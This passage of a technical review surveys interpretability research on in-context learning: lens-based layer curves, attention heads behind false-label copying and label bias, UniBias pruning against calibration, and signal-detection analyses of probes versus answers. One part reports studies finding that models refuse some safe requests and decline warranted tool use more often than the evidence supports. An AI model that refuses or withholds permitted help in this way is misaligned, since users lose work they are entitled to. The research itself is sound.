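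It is less certain that the five heads work by copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads in twelve models with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the demonstrations define. Heads that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other. Removing induction heads seemed to hurt accuracy on tasks with demonstrations, but when Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing the other induction heads reduced accuracy in models above one billion parameters about as much as removing random heads. The GPT-J experiment had no such control, so some of its five heads may carry the rule behind the false labels as well as copy the labels.

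Another possibility is that induction heads mainly identify which labels are available. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) distinguished heads that move the state towards the set of candidate labels from heads that pick out the correct label within that set. Induction heads overlapped much more with the first group. The researchers suggest that this may explain why induction heads helped the model answer correctly in some experiments but led it to wrong answers in others.

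### How far to trust the layer curves

All of these curves depend on the logit lens. Halawi and colleagues regard its successes as stronger evidence than a probe's. A hidden state has so many dimensions that a trained probe can often find an easy distinction somewhere in it, whereas the lens has no parameters to fit.

The argument holds when the lens works, but the lens does not work on every model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, the top prediction was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favored some tokens over others. Averaged over many texts, its token probabilities diverged from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared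 with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

The tuned lens corrects for the shift in how features are represented between layers. It first translates each layer's state into the form that the last layer uses:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues trained the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ for each layer on ordinary text to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the training target is the model's own output, training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model does not use. To check this, they erased directions from the state at one layer of a small Pythia model. Directions whose erasure had a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

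The tuned lens revealed overthinking in BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens had not worked. The effect was modest. On SICK, which has three labels, accuracy under false demonstrations peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and then fell to chance, or about 0.33.

The similarity of the curves in the first layers is also weak evidence. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that under the tuned lens, the top predictions of early layers are mostly very common tokens. The curves would be similar in these layers if the model had not yet formed an answer for false demonstrations to change.

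Calibration protects the GPT-J curves from one of these problems. Comparing scores with the median cancels any amount that the lens adds equally to a label's score for every input. Without calibration, early-layer results were much noisier and on some datasets no better than chance, though overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

Without that protection, demonstrations can sharply reduce accuracy. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all carried the same label, such as "cat", and then asked them to label a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens decoded "dog" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 but 0% of the time by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

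But every test item in this comparison was a dog, so a lens biased toward "dog" whatever the description would also have scored 100%. This is a real possibility, because in the control run, which used balanced labels, the lens again decoded "dog" almost every time in the middle layers, even though accuracy at the output was only 49%. Liu argues that comparing the two runs controls for lens bias, since both use the same lens and the same target word. The comparison supports the claim that the demonstrations make a difference in the upper layers, but it does not establish that the middle layers had recognized a dog.

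Activation patching gives firmer evidence of where the demonstrations act. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of three layers from a run with correct demonstrations into the misled run. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the correct run. Layer 7 of 16 mattered most, so here too the effect began near the middle of the network. But because the copied activations came from the correct run, the increase does not show that the misled run contained the right answer.

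### Does the model know the right answer?

Part of the evidence from GPT-J fits Halawi and colleagues' original conjecture that the model represents the right answer internally but copies the wrong one from the demonstrations. Answers read from layer 16 are more accurate than the final output, and a few identifiable attention heads cause much of the later drop in accuracy. However, two other explanations could account for the same accuracy curves without any conflict between what the model represents as true and what it answers.

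One explanation is that late layers are bad for this kind of task in general. Halawi and colleagues report that decoding at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even with correct demonstrations. They suggest a mismatch between the training objective, predicting ordinary text, and the task of choosing among a few labels. A general mismatch cannot explain GPT-J's 10-point gain with false labels, since removing the same layers slightly lowered its accuracy with correct labels. It could explain GPT-NeoX's gain, which was small and about the same with false and correct labels.

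The other possibility is that the model learns a new meaning for the labels. After 40 demonstrations in which every vegetable is a "sport", a reader could reasonably conclude that "sport" means "vegetable" in this prompt. Calling the beet a sport would then be correct under that convention, and the model would have no true belief to suppress.

Halawi and colleagues tested a simple form of this idea on film reviews by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". With both sets of labels, accuracy was higher at earlier layers than at the end. But under false demonstrations, the early layers did better than chance only with the meaningful labels, so their right answers must depend on what "Positive" and "Negative" ordinarily mean.

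This rules out a model that treats the labels as arbitrary symbols throughout, but not one that first classifies the review in the ordinary way and then applies the prompt's swap. The second kind of model would also show the right label in its middle layers and the wrong one at the end. The "A" and "B" version cannot rule out that model, because nothing in a swapped prompt indicates that "A" was meant to stand for positive reviews, so early accuracy could not exceed chance unless the model favored that pairing for some other reason. The control also used only one dataset.

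With few demonstrations, models do not fully adopt swapped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight film reviews with swapped labels, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% without demonstrations to 47.4%. Following the swap fully would have brought accuracy close to 0%, and ignoring it would have kept accuracy near 90%. The ordinary meaning of the labels and the rule in the prompt both seem to affect the answers, and neither consistently determines them.

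Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) observed a two-step process of this kind more directly in arithmetic. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, they gave six models sums that were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. All six learned to add the extra one, and the best were nearly perfect after eight examples. The models could not have copied the required answer, because it never appeared among the examples.

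Ye and colleagues traced the process in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Their account has three stages:

1. At each example, the model prepares the ordinary sum. When the prompt gives a different number, attention heads at that number's position register the discrepancy.
2. At the new sum, a second group of heads retrieves this information and writes the instruction to add one. Each head contributes a part. One raises the probability of the next number up, for instance, and another lowers that of the ordinary sum.
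3. Heads in the last two layers combine the results into the final answer.

Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads, because these heads transfer an operation from the examples, whereas ordinary induction heads transfer a token. The intact model solved 86% of the altered sums. When they replaced the outputs of six such heads with those from a run on ordinary sums, the model solved none and gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The same six heads also contributed when the examples shifted every multiple-choice answer by one letter (A to B, B to C), which is close to a permuted-label prompt. Copying may still play a part, since Gemma-2 was more accurate when the required answer appeared among the examples.

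Ye and colleagues describe both their experiment and the false-label one as two-step tasks:

z = f(g(x))

In the false-label experiment, g classifies the text and f swaps the labels. In the arithmetic experiment, g adds the two numbers and f adds one. On this account, the right answer in the middle layers is an intermediate result the model needs to follow the prompt. The model has to compute 6 before answering that 3 + 3 = 7. Finding the 6 inside the network does not show that the model also represents 7 as false.

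The layer at which false demonstrations change the answer seems to depend on the task. In Llama-2-7B, the function induction heads for arithmetic were in the last three layers, whereas the curves for false classification labels had separated by layers 13 to 17. So no single critical layer divides that model into a part that represents the truth and a part that produces the answer.

The heads that make Gemma-2 repeat a prompt's false arithmetic also help it decode simple ciphers and add in base 8. Ye and colleagues warn that switching such heads off to make a model more truthful could damage these abilities.

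## What does deleting biased heads and feed-forward vectors show?

False demonstrations change the rule the examples in a prompt seem to follow. Label bias and recency bias are simpler, because they pull every answer towards the same label, whatever the new input. If a few components produce that pull, deleting them should restore correct answers. Zhou and colleagues designed UniBias to find and delete such components. Its results should be compared with those from correcting only the output probabilities, which already removes much of the bias.

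### How much an output correction recovers

Zhao and colleagues introduced the standard correction, contextual calibration. It estimates the pull by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A", after the usual examples. It then divides each label's probability for the real input x by its probability for the empty one, and picks the label with the largest result:

answer = the label y that maximizes p(y | x) / p(y | "N/A")

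Suppose GPT-3, which rated "N/A" 61.8% positive, rates a real review 60% positive. Dividing each probability by its "N/A" value gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative". With two labels, the method moves the decision threshold from 50% to 61.8% without changing how the reviews rank against one another.

Moving the threshold can be enough to get high accuracy. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold, 68%, gave 94% accuracy. Across their tasks and prompts, contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

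Contextual calibration fails when "N/A" gives a poor estimate of the model's bias toward a label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J random English words in a hate speech task, and it favored neither "neutral" nor "hate". When they drew the random words from the hate speech dataset, the probability of "hate" rose to 0.95. Their variant, domain-context calibration, therefore replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts and averages over 20 samples. On three datasets of tweets, without examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9.

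### How UniBias chooses what to delete

UniBias applies the logit lens to single components. For an attention head, it decodes the head's output at the last position and keeps only the scores of the label tokens. For a feed-forward vector, it decodes the vector itself, which training has fixed, and records the weight that each input gives it. A component counts as biased if it meets three conditions on a small set of sample inputs:

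1. Its label scores have a high average sum, so its output is relevant to the choice of label.
2. Its scores for the different labels lie far from their common mean, so it favors some labels over others.
3. Its contribution hardly varies between inputs. The measure is the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

The third condition does most of the work. Suppose one head gives "positive" a score of 4 and "negative" a score of 1 on every review. Its coefficient of variation is 0, and UniBias flags it. Another head gives 4 to whichever label is right and 1 to the other. On any single review it is just as lopsided, but over a balanced set each label's score has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, for a coefficient of 0.6. A low enough threshold spares this head, which is carrying the answer. (The printed formula for the second condition adds up signed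 deviations from the mean, which always cancel to zero, so the method presumably uses their absolute size.)

Each condition needs a threshold. UniBias tries many combinations of thresholds on 20 examples per class and keeps the one that leaves the average label scores most evenly balanced. Different combinations often select the same components. For the feed-forward vectors on SST-2, a set of film reviews, 80 combinations led to only four different selections. UniBias then masks the selected components whenever the model performs that task.

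### The biased components in Llama-2 7B

Before testing the method, Zhou and colleagues looked for the sources of three biases in Llama-2 7B.

For label bias, they added up the scores that feed-forward vectors give to each label word, counting only vectors for which the word was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. "Positive" had a higher total than "negative", and the model also predicted it more often when the prompt contained no examples. Both differences were larger between "good" and "bad". With "satisfied" and "disappointed", the negative word had the higher total and was predicted more often. The totals are calculated without any input, so the preference is stored in the weights, and the prompt affects it only through the choice of label words.

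Recency bias depends on the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that some heads consistently attend more to the last example. One of them, head 29 of layer 16, did so whether that example was positive or negative. Head 19 of the same layer follows the content of the review instead. It divided its attention almost evenly on average, but tended to attend more to the example whose label was right for the new review. Choosing the label that received more attention from this head would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly. If all 1,024 heads in Llama-2 7B picked labels at random, the chance that any of them would score 35 or more is below 0.1%, so the result is unlikely to come from searching through many heads.

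On multiple-choice questions, the feed-forward totals favor the letter "A", and an attention head favors whichever option comes first. Option A usually comes first, so the two preferences add up.

### Accuracy after the deletion

Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias on twelve classification and multiple-choice datasets. They put one example per class in the prompt and repeated the test with five different sets of examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

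| Model | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration | UniBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 67.07 | 68.49 | 68.70 | 70.46 |
| Llama-2 13B | 72.54 | 73.06 | 72.08 | 75.51 |

UniBias scores about 3 points higher than the uncorrected model at both sizes. The best output correction achieves about half of that gain on the 7B model and less than a fifth on the 13B model.

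A few datasets account for much of the improvement. On the 7B model, more than half comes from two sets of film reviews and a question-sorting task. On the 13B model, over 40% comes from COPA, a reasoning test with only 100 questions. On the SST-2 reviews, the 7B model scores 87.22% without correction, 94.15% with domain-context calibration and 94.54% with UniBias, so output correction alone gives nearly all of the gain. On ARC, the science exam that Zhou and colleagues used to study the preference for option A, deleting the biased components and dividing by the "N/A" probabilities each raise the score from 51.90% to 53.10%.

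UniBias also makes accuracy depend less on the prompt. When the experimenters changed the choice of examples, their order or the prompt format, the 7B model's accuracy varied by 8 to 26 points without UniBias and by less than 4 points with it.

Attention heads matter more than feed-forward vectors. Averaged over the twelve datasets, deleting only the flagged heads gives 69.7% on the 7B model, and deleting only the flagged vectors gives 68.4%.

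### Is deletion more than a change of threshold?

If a head adds the same amount c to the log-odds of "positive" on every input, and no later layer uses its output, deleting it subtracts c from every input's log-odds, apart from a small effect of LayerNorm's rescaling. This is the same operation as contextual calibration, and it doesn't change the ranking of the inputs. UniBias selects components because they are nearly constant, so much of its direct effect should be a constant shift like this.

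UniBias's lead over calibration then has two possible explanations. UniBias may estimate the constant shift better, because it uses real examples where calibration uses "N/A" or random words. Or deletion may improve the ranking, because later layers use the flagged heads' output and work better without it. Fitting the best constant shift on the same 20 examples per class and comparing accuracies would separate these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this. They tested prototypical calibration, which fits a decision boundary to the model's outputs, with 200 examples per class. It reached only 66.81% on the 7B model, so more data does not guarantee a better output correction.

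The heads' position makes it likely that they affect later layers. Zhou and colleagues listed eight heads that UniBias flagged on many tasks. Deleting just these eight, without a separate search for each task, raised average accuracy on six datasets from 70.84% to 73.98%. Seven of them are in layers 16 to 19 of 32 (counting from 0), close to where the accuracy curves for correct and false demonstrations separate in the same model. At least twelve layers follow these seven heads, so a readout that included them would take up almost half the network.

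This limits what a restored answer can show about the original, biased run. After the deletion, the model evidently has enough information to answer correctly. But the later layers now receive a different input, and they may compute the right answer only because the bias is gone. Contextual calibration recovers less, but it gives clearer evidence because it doesn't change the model's internal computation. Any right answer it recovers was already implicit in the biased run's output scores.

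Neither method measures a representation of truth. UniBias balances label scores, and most of its test sets have roughly balanced classes, so accuracy will rise wherever the model can tell the classes apart. The model must represent sentiment to tell a favorable review from an unfavorable one, but it need not represent the statement "this review is positive" as true.

### When the same heads carry the answer and the bias

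UniBias assumes that some components mostly carry bias while others carry the answer. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, found a case where this assumption fails. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J sentences labeled "foo" or "bar", words with no natural link to the classes. In each model, twelve heads were essential, and disabling the heads for the right label cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% on average. Each of these heads compares the new sentence with the earlier ones and copies the labels of those that match.

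The biases arise inside this comparison. A label with more examples collects more attention in total, which produces majority-label bias. The attention scores also depend directly on position and favor later examples, which produces recency bias. Deleting the heads would remove both the answer and the bias, so Yu and Ananiadou adjusted them instead. Giving extra weight to the rarer label reduced the effect of unbalanced examples by 22%. Removing the position term from the heads reduced the variation in accuracy between example orderings by 17%.

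Most of the order effect therefore remained. Even without the position term, the heads attended differently when the examples were reordered. Yu and Ananiadou attribute this to shallow layers, where the last position takes up different amounts of information from near and distant examples. If they are right, the order of the examples changes the internal state before the heads that copy the labels act on it.

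Some lopsided heads work against the bias. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied the same kind of task in three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads copy matching labels and lean towards recent ones. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the most recent label. The effects of the two groups roughly cancel when the prompt contains twelve examples.

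Removing the brake heads raised the model's average score but also made it more biased, so a better score does not always mean less bias. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. It rose by 1.39, which multiplies the odds of the right label by about four, compared with 0.22 when they removed 24 random heads. Without the brake heads, though, the model favored whichever label came last.

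The last label in a fixed prompt is the same for every test input, so a brake's output could look as lopsided and constant as a biased head's. UniBias may avoid deleting brakes only because its first condition requires high label scores, and a brake mainly lowers a label's score.

The effect is also spread across many heads. When Gao and Gao removed heads from Qwen3-4B one at a time, the margin never changed by more than 0.14, but removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of 24 brakes had almost no detectable effect, but removing all of them raised the margin by 1.90. A search that tests heads individually could miss a group like this.

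When a head has several functions, a narrower edit than deleting it may help. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) addresses social bias, for example in heads that respond to gendered pronouns. Its method subtracts only the part of a head's output that lies in a four-dimensional "bias subspace".

### Edits close to the output

If a bias arises just before the output, removing it there should reveal correct answers with few side effects. Digit bias is a good test of this. Small digits are more common than large ones in ordinary text, and Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that language models overuse them even on arithmetic problems whose answers contain every digit equally often. They traced the preference mainly to feed-forward neurons in the last layers. They then deleted the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1, but only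 while the model was writing digits.

The deletion reduced the bias but did little for accuracy. On a task that asked for roots to the nearest integer, the share of 1s among Mistral-7B's digits fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, while accuracy stayed below 1%. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 points. On linear equations, the deletion corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so it must also have made about 4.4% of the answers wrong. Shao and colleagues present the method as a causal probe rather than a remedy. The corrected answers show that digit bias causes some errors, but for most wrong answers there is no sign that the bias overrode a correct digit the model had already computed.

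In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) edited the unembedding, which is the readout in the narrow sense. They shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions and subtracted the average final vector for orderings the model got right from the average for those it got wrong. They found the 32 dimensions where this difference interacted most strongly with the unembedding and set the corresponding weights to zero. On ARC, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B rose from 52.3% to 56.7%, while that of Mistral-7B, which already had much less option bias, fell from 67.4% to 67.2%.

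The unembedding is the same for every ordering of the options, so this success doesn't show that the bias originates there. The bias is already in the final vector, and the edit stops the unembedding from using part of it. Choi and colleagues report that the difference between wrong and right orderings is largest in the last layers, but some of that increase would appear anyway, because they measured the difference's absolute length and vectors in the residual stream generally get longer with depth. Changing the prompt also helped more than changing the weights. When they added "I don't know" to the options and ignored it when choosing the answer, Llama-3-8B reached 60.7%.

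### Comparisons that a deletion needs

A deletion can appear to remove bias because it damages the model. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) audited a method for finding heads behind social bias. Social bias has little in common with label bias, but researchers search for both in the same way. The models answered questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and an answer counted as unfair if it picked a group. One deletion in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to lower the rate of unfair answers by 0.127, but 31% of the output had become impossible to classify. None of the valid deletions of supposed bias heads lowered the rate. Deleting random heads from the same layers gave rates from 0.641 to 1.000, so a comparison with a single random set could have supported almost any conclusion.

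UniBias is safer in one respect, because a damaged model would lose accuracy on balanced datasets. Its threshold search lacks this protection, because a model that has lost all information about the input may also produce balanced label scores. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their results with deleting random heads from the same layers. Gao and Gao did make that comparison, and Halawi and colleagues made a similar one for false induction heads, but without matching layers.

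The value that replaces a deleted output also matters. Gao and Gao kept 67 heads they had identified, along with the late feed-forward layers, and replaced every other head's output at the last position with its average over ordinary text. The margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79, but keeping a random set of heads gave −0.83, so the test did not distinguish the two sets. When the averages came from closely matched prompts, keeping a slightly larger set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin, clearly more than keeping random sets did.

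This choice suggests a test for UniBias. If a flagged head's push towards a label is constant, replacing the head's output with its average under the same prompt would keep the push and remove only what varies between inputs. Accuracy should then stay at its biased level. If it rose, the head must have been reducing accuracy in some way other than through label bias.

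## Does a prompt move the decision threshold or the information behind it?

Contextual calibration corrects many answers without changing how the model ranks the inputs, so part of a prompt's effect must be a misplaced decision threshold. Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how far a prompt moves the threshold and how much it damages the ranking.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a model labels a set of claims "True" or "False". A hit is a "True" answer to a true claim, and a false alarm is a "True" answer to a false one. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA, the theory calculates sensitivity (d') and criterion (c):

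d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that each claim gives the model some amount of evidence, which follows one bell curve for true claims and another, equally wide, for false ones. The distance between the centers of the two curves is d', and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centers. A negative c means that the model says "True" too readily.

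With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, d' is about 2 and c is 0. If a biased prompt raises hits to 98% and false alarms to 50%, d' is still about 2, because z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.50) is 0, but c falls to about −1. If half the claims are true, accuracy drops from 84% to 74%, even though the model separates true claims from false ones as well as before. Moving the threshold back would restore the original accuracy. If the prompt had instead led to 69% hits and 31% false alarms, c would still be 0 but d' would be about 1, and no threshold could restore the original accuracy.

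With a model's graded preferences, one can also calculate sensitivity without choosing a threshold, as d' = √2 · z(AUROC). A negative value means that false claims tend to score higher than true ones, which a shift in the threshold cannot cause.

### Represented but misread

Laubrock used these measures to compare internal states with answers in six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. The answer score was the log-odds of "KI" (AI) against "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the two options. To measure internal states, he fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the last prompt position, two thirds of the way through the network.

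The probes' median d' was 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d' of the models' answers was often close to zero and sometimes well below it. The post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it gave the human text the higher "AI" score in about three of four human–AI pairs.

In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same yes/no answer to more than 95% of the texts, which by itself would suggest a threshold problem. A better threshold would have made these answers more varied, but not much more accurate where the scores behind them were in nearly random or reversed order. Villuri and colleagues attribute gaps between probes and answers mainly to miscalibrated thresholds. Laubrock objects that a threshold cannot explain sensitivity below chance.

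Authorship is "represented" here only in a weak sense. A classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the probes may have picked up ordinary features of style rather than anything like a judgment about authorship. These features also differed between text types. In the Gemma models, probes trained on newspaper segments had a median d' of −0.46 on chats. A model that classified chats using cues valid for news would therefore score below chance without misreading any general representation of authorship.

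On the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the answers' d' in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across model families. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models while they judged the textbook summaries. From layer 14 of 32 onward, only the states at positions after the text carried the difference. In lower layers, the text's own states carried part of it in one of the two models. So post-training mostly changed how these later positions took up information from the text, well before the final layers.

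Changes to the prompt also affected sensitivity. Putting the question before the text changed the effect of post-training by an average of 0.30 per comparison, compared with an average effect size of 0.43. Correctly labeled examples could also improve the ranking. With 16 of them in the prompt, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, it rose from −0.21 to +0.48.

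### What a stated base rate does

In a more controlled test, Laubrock added a sentence saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This tells the model nothing about any particular text, so an ideal observer would shift only the criterion. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

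The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The average shift over all 72 was 1.19. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, although the change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in three. Reversing the order of the answer options similarly changed the criterion by 0.78 on average and sensitivity by 0.16.

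The models' log-odds did not shift by the ideal amount. In the base models they rose by 0.18 to 1.40, which was too little but nearly equal for all texts. In five of the six post-trained models they rose by 3.67 to 10.93, and the rise varied considerably between texts. An unequal shift can change how the texts rank, so in these five models the sentence did more than move the threshold.

Post-trained models also give more extreme log-odds in general. If post-training multiplied every score by the same factor, the shift would grow even if the base rate had gained no weight relative to the text. Laubrock therefore divided the shift by the spread of scores within each class. By this measure, the base rate still gained weight in five of six model families. But when he reworded the sentence to give the human share first, the base rate gained weight in only one of the three families he retested.

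### The same comparison for true and false statements

Laubrock repeated the comparison with truth judgments on 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives d', whose highest measurable value with this many pairs is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
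| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models rarely used either answer word, so their scores are less reliable. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models failed most clearly. Both answered "False" almost every time, with criteria of 2.6 and 3.0, and ranked the statements badly, so they had both a threshold problem and a sensitivity problem.

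Putting the statement before the question, rather than after it, lowered sensitivity (d') from 0.80 to −0.14 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to −2.13 in Apertus. A prompt can therefore change how well a model's answers separate true from false statements, even if it adds no misleading content.

Whether the base models appear to have represented the truth depends on which statements the probe was trained on. The probes in the table were trained on negated statements. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d' of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. These probes apparently tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The models' answers may have depended on the same direction, which works for affirmative statements and fails for negated ones, but Laubrock did not test this statement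 by statement.

Fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, while in Apertus it mostly changed later processing. Laubrock copied only the hidden states for the statement from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into its base version at layer 12, which transferred 82% of the improvement in its answers. The same kind of copying in Apertus transferred at most 23% at any layer, but copying the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10.

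### Temperature, refusals and actions

Dividing all logits by a temperature T before the model samples a token seems a natural way to move its threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing T does only that. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures (168,000 trials). The evidence in each trial was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so sensitivity measured how well this measure of confidence separated a model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

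Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 and the criterion became less extreme. Higher temperatures did not add knowledge. The base version of Llama-3-8B answered 59.2% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest. Higher temperatures change which answer the model writes and spread out the log-probabilities, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. This would not happen in a yes/no judgment read directly from the logits, as in Laubrock's experiments, because temperature turns a log-odds of m into m/T, which changes neither its sign nor the ranking.

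Cacioli also found that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions, which violates the assumption that the two curves are equally wide. When the widths differ, moving the threshold alone can change d'. Suppose z(H) rises by only 0.6 for each unit of z(FA), a typical value for the two instruction-tuned models. A looser threshold that raises z(FA) from −1 to 0 then lowers d' by 0.4, even though no information is lost. Laubrock's measure avoids this problem because it uses the whole ranking.

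Two studies from autumn 2026 apply the theory to refusals and actions rather than judgments of truth. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. The kind of prompt explained 28.6% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the criterion, but only 8.0% of that in d'. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing (average criterion 0.302) than when it stressed answering (0.553). At a d' of 2.4, this difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and of safe requests from 4% to 7%.

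The average d' ranged from 2.25 for prompts that told models to rely on evidence to 2.46 for prompts that told them to answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated each d' from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, so unequal curves could account for some of this small difference.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models choose to act. On a tool-use benchmark, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. To compare thresholds across 44 models, the researchers wrote questions with a computable amount of evidence, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. The evidence, ΔU, is how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring the room. They then fitted the rate of "Yes" answers:

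P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

Here σ is the logistic function, the slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the criterion. Of 21 models with a well-determined criterion, 18 answered "Yes" less often than the evidence warranted.

A high τ can also come from a preference for the word "No". To separate this preference from the threshold on the evidence, Dong and colleagues asked some questions in reverse ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant acting. If τ_d is the threshold and b the preference for "No", the normal wording gives τ_d + b and the reversed one τ_d − b. Readings of +4 and −3, for example, would give a τ_d of 0.5 and a b of 3.5. The preference for "No" explained most of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models tested, while the other 12 remained cautious without it.

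### Reading the final hidden state directly

Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, tried to improve the ranking itself by ignoring the label words' scores. Their method, hidden calibration, classifies an input from its last hidden state, the vector passed to the unembedding. They run the model on 16 labeled inputs per class, each preceded by the usual examples, and average the last hidden states for each class. A new input gets the label of the class whose average, or centroid, is nearest to its own last hidden state.

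With two classes, choosing the nearer centroid is the same as checking the sign of

(h̄₊ − h̄₋) · h + constant

where h is the new hidden state and h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the centroids. Ordinary answers depend instead on the direction between the unembedding rows of the two label words. Hidden calibration can therefore raise sensitivity, because it reads the same state along a different direction.

The table gives macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over classes, in percent) for Llama 2 7B with four examples in the prompt.

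| Method | Average of ten datasets | Laptop reviews, three classes | Film reviews, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.31 | 53.76 | 69.31 |
| Contextual calibration | 42.01 | 54.21 | 90.86 |
| Domain-context calibration | 41.62 | 54.14 | 91.84 |
| Centroids of full-vocabulary probabilities | 49.80 | 64.55 | 89.55 |
| Hidden calibration | 59.95 | 71.38 | 92.26 |

On film reviews, correcting the label probabilities achieves nearly the whole gain, so the original problem was mostly the threshold. On laptop reviews, these corrections add less than one point while hidden calibration adds almost 18, so the final state contained information about the class that the label words' scores did not capture well.

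Cho and colleagues support the method with an argument from information theory. The model computes the hidden state from the input and the token scores from the hidden state:

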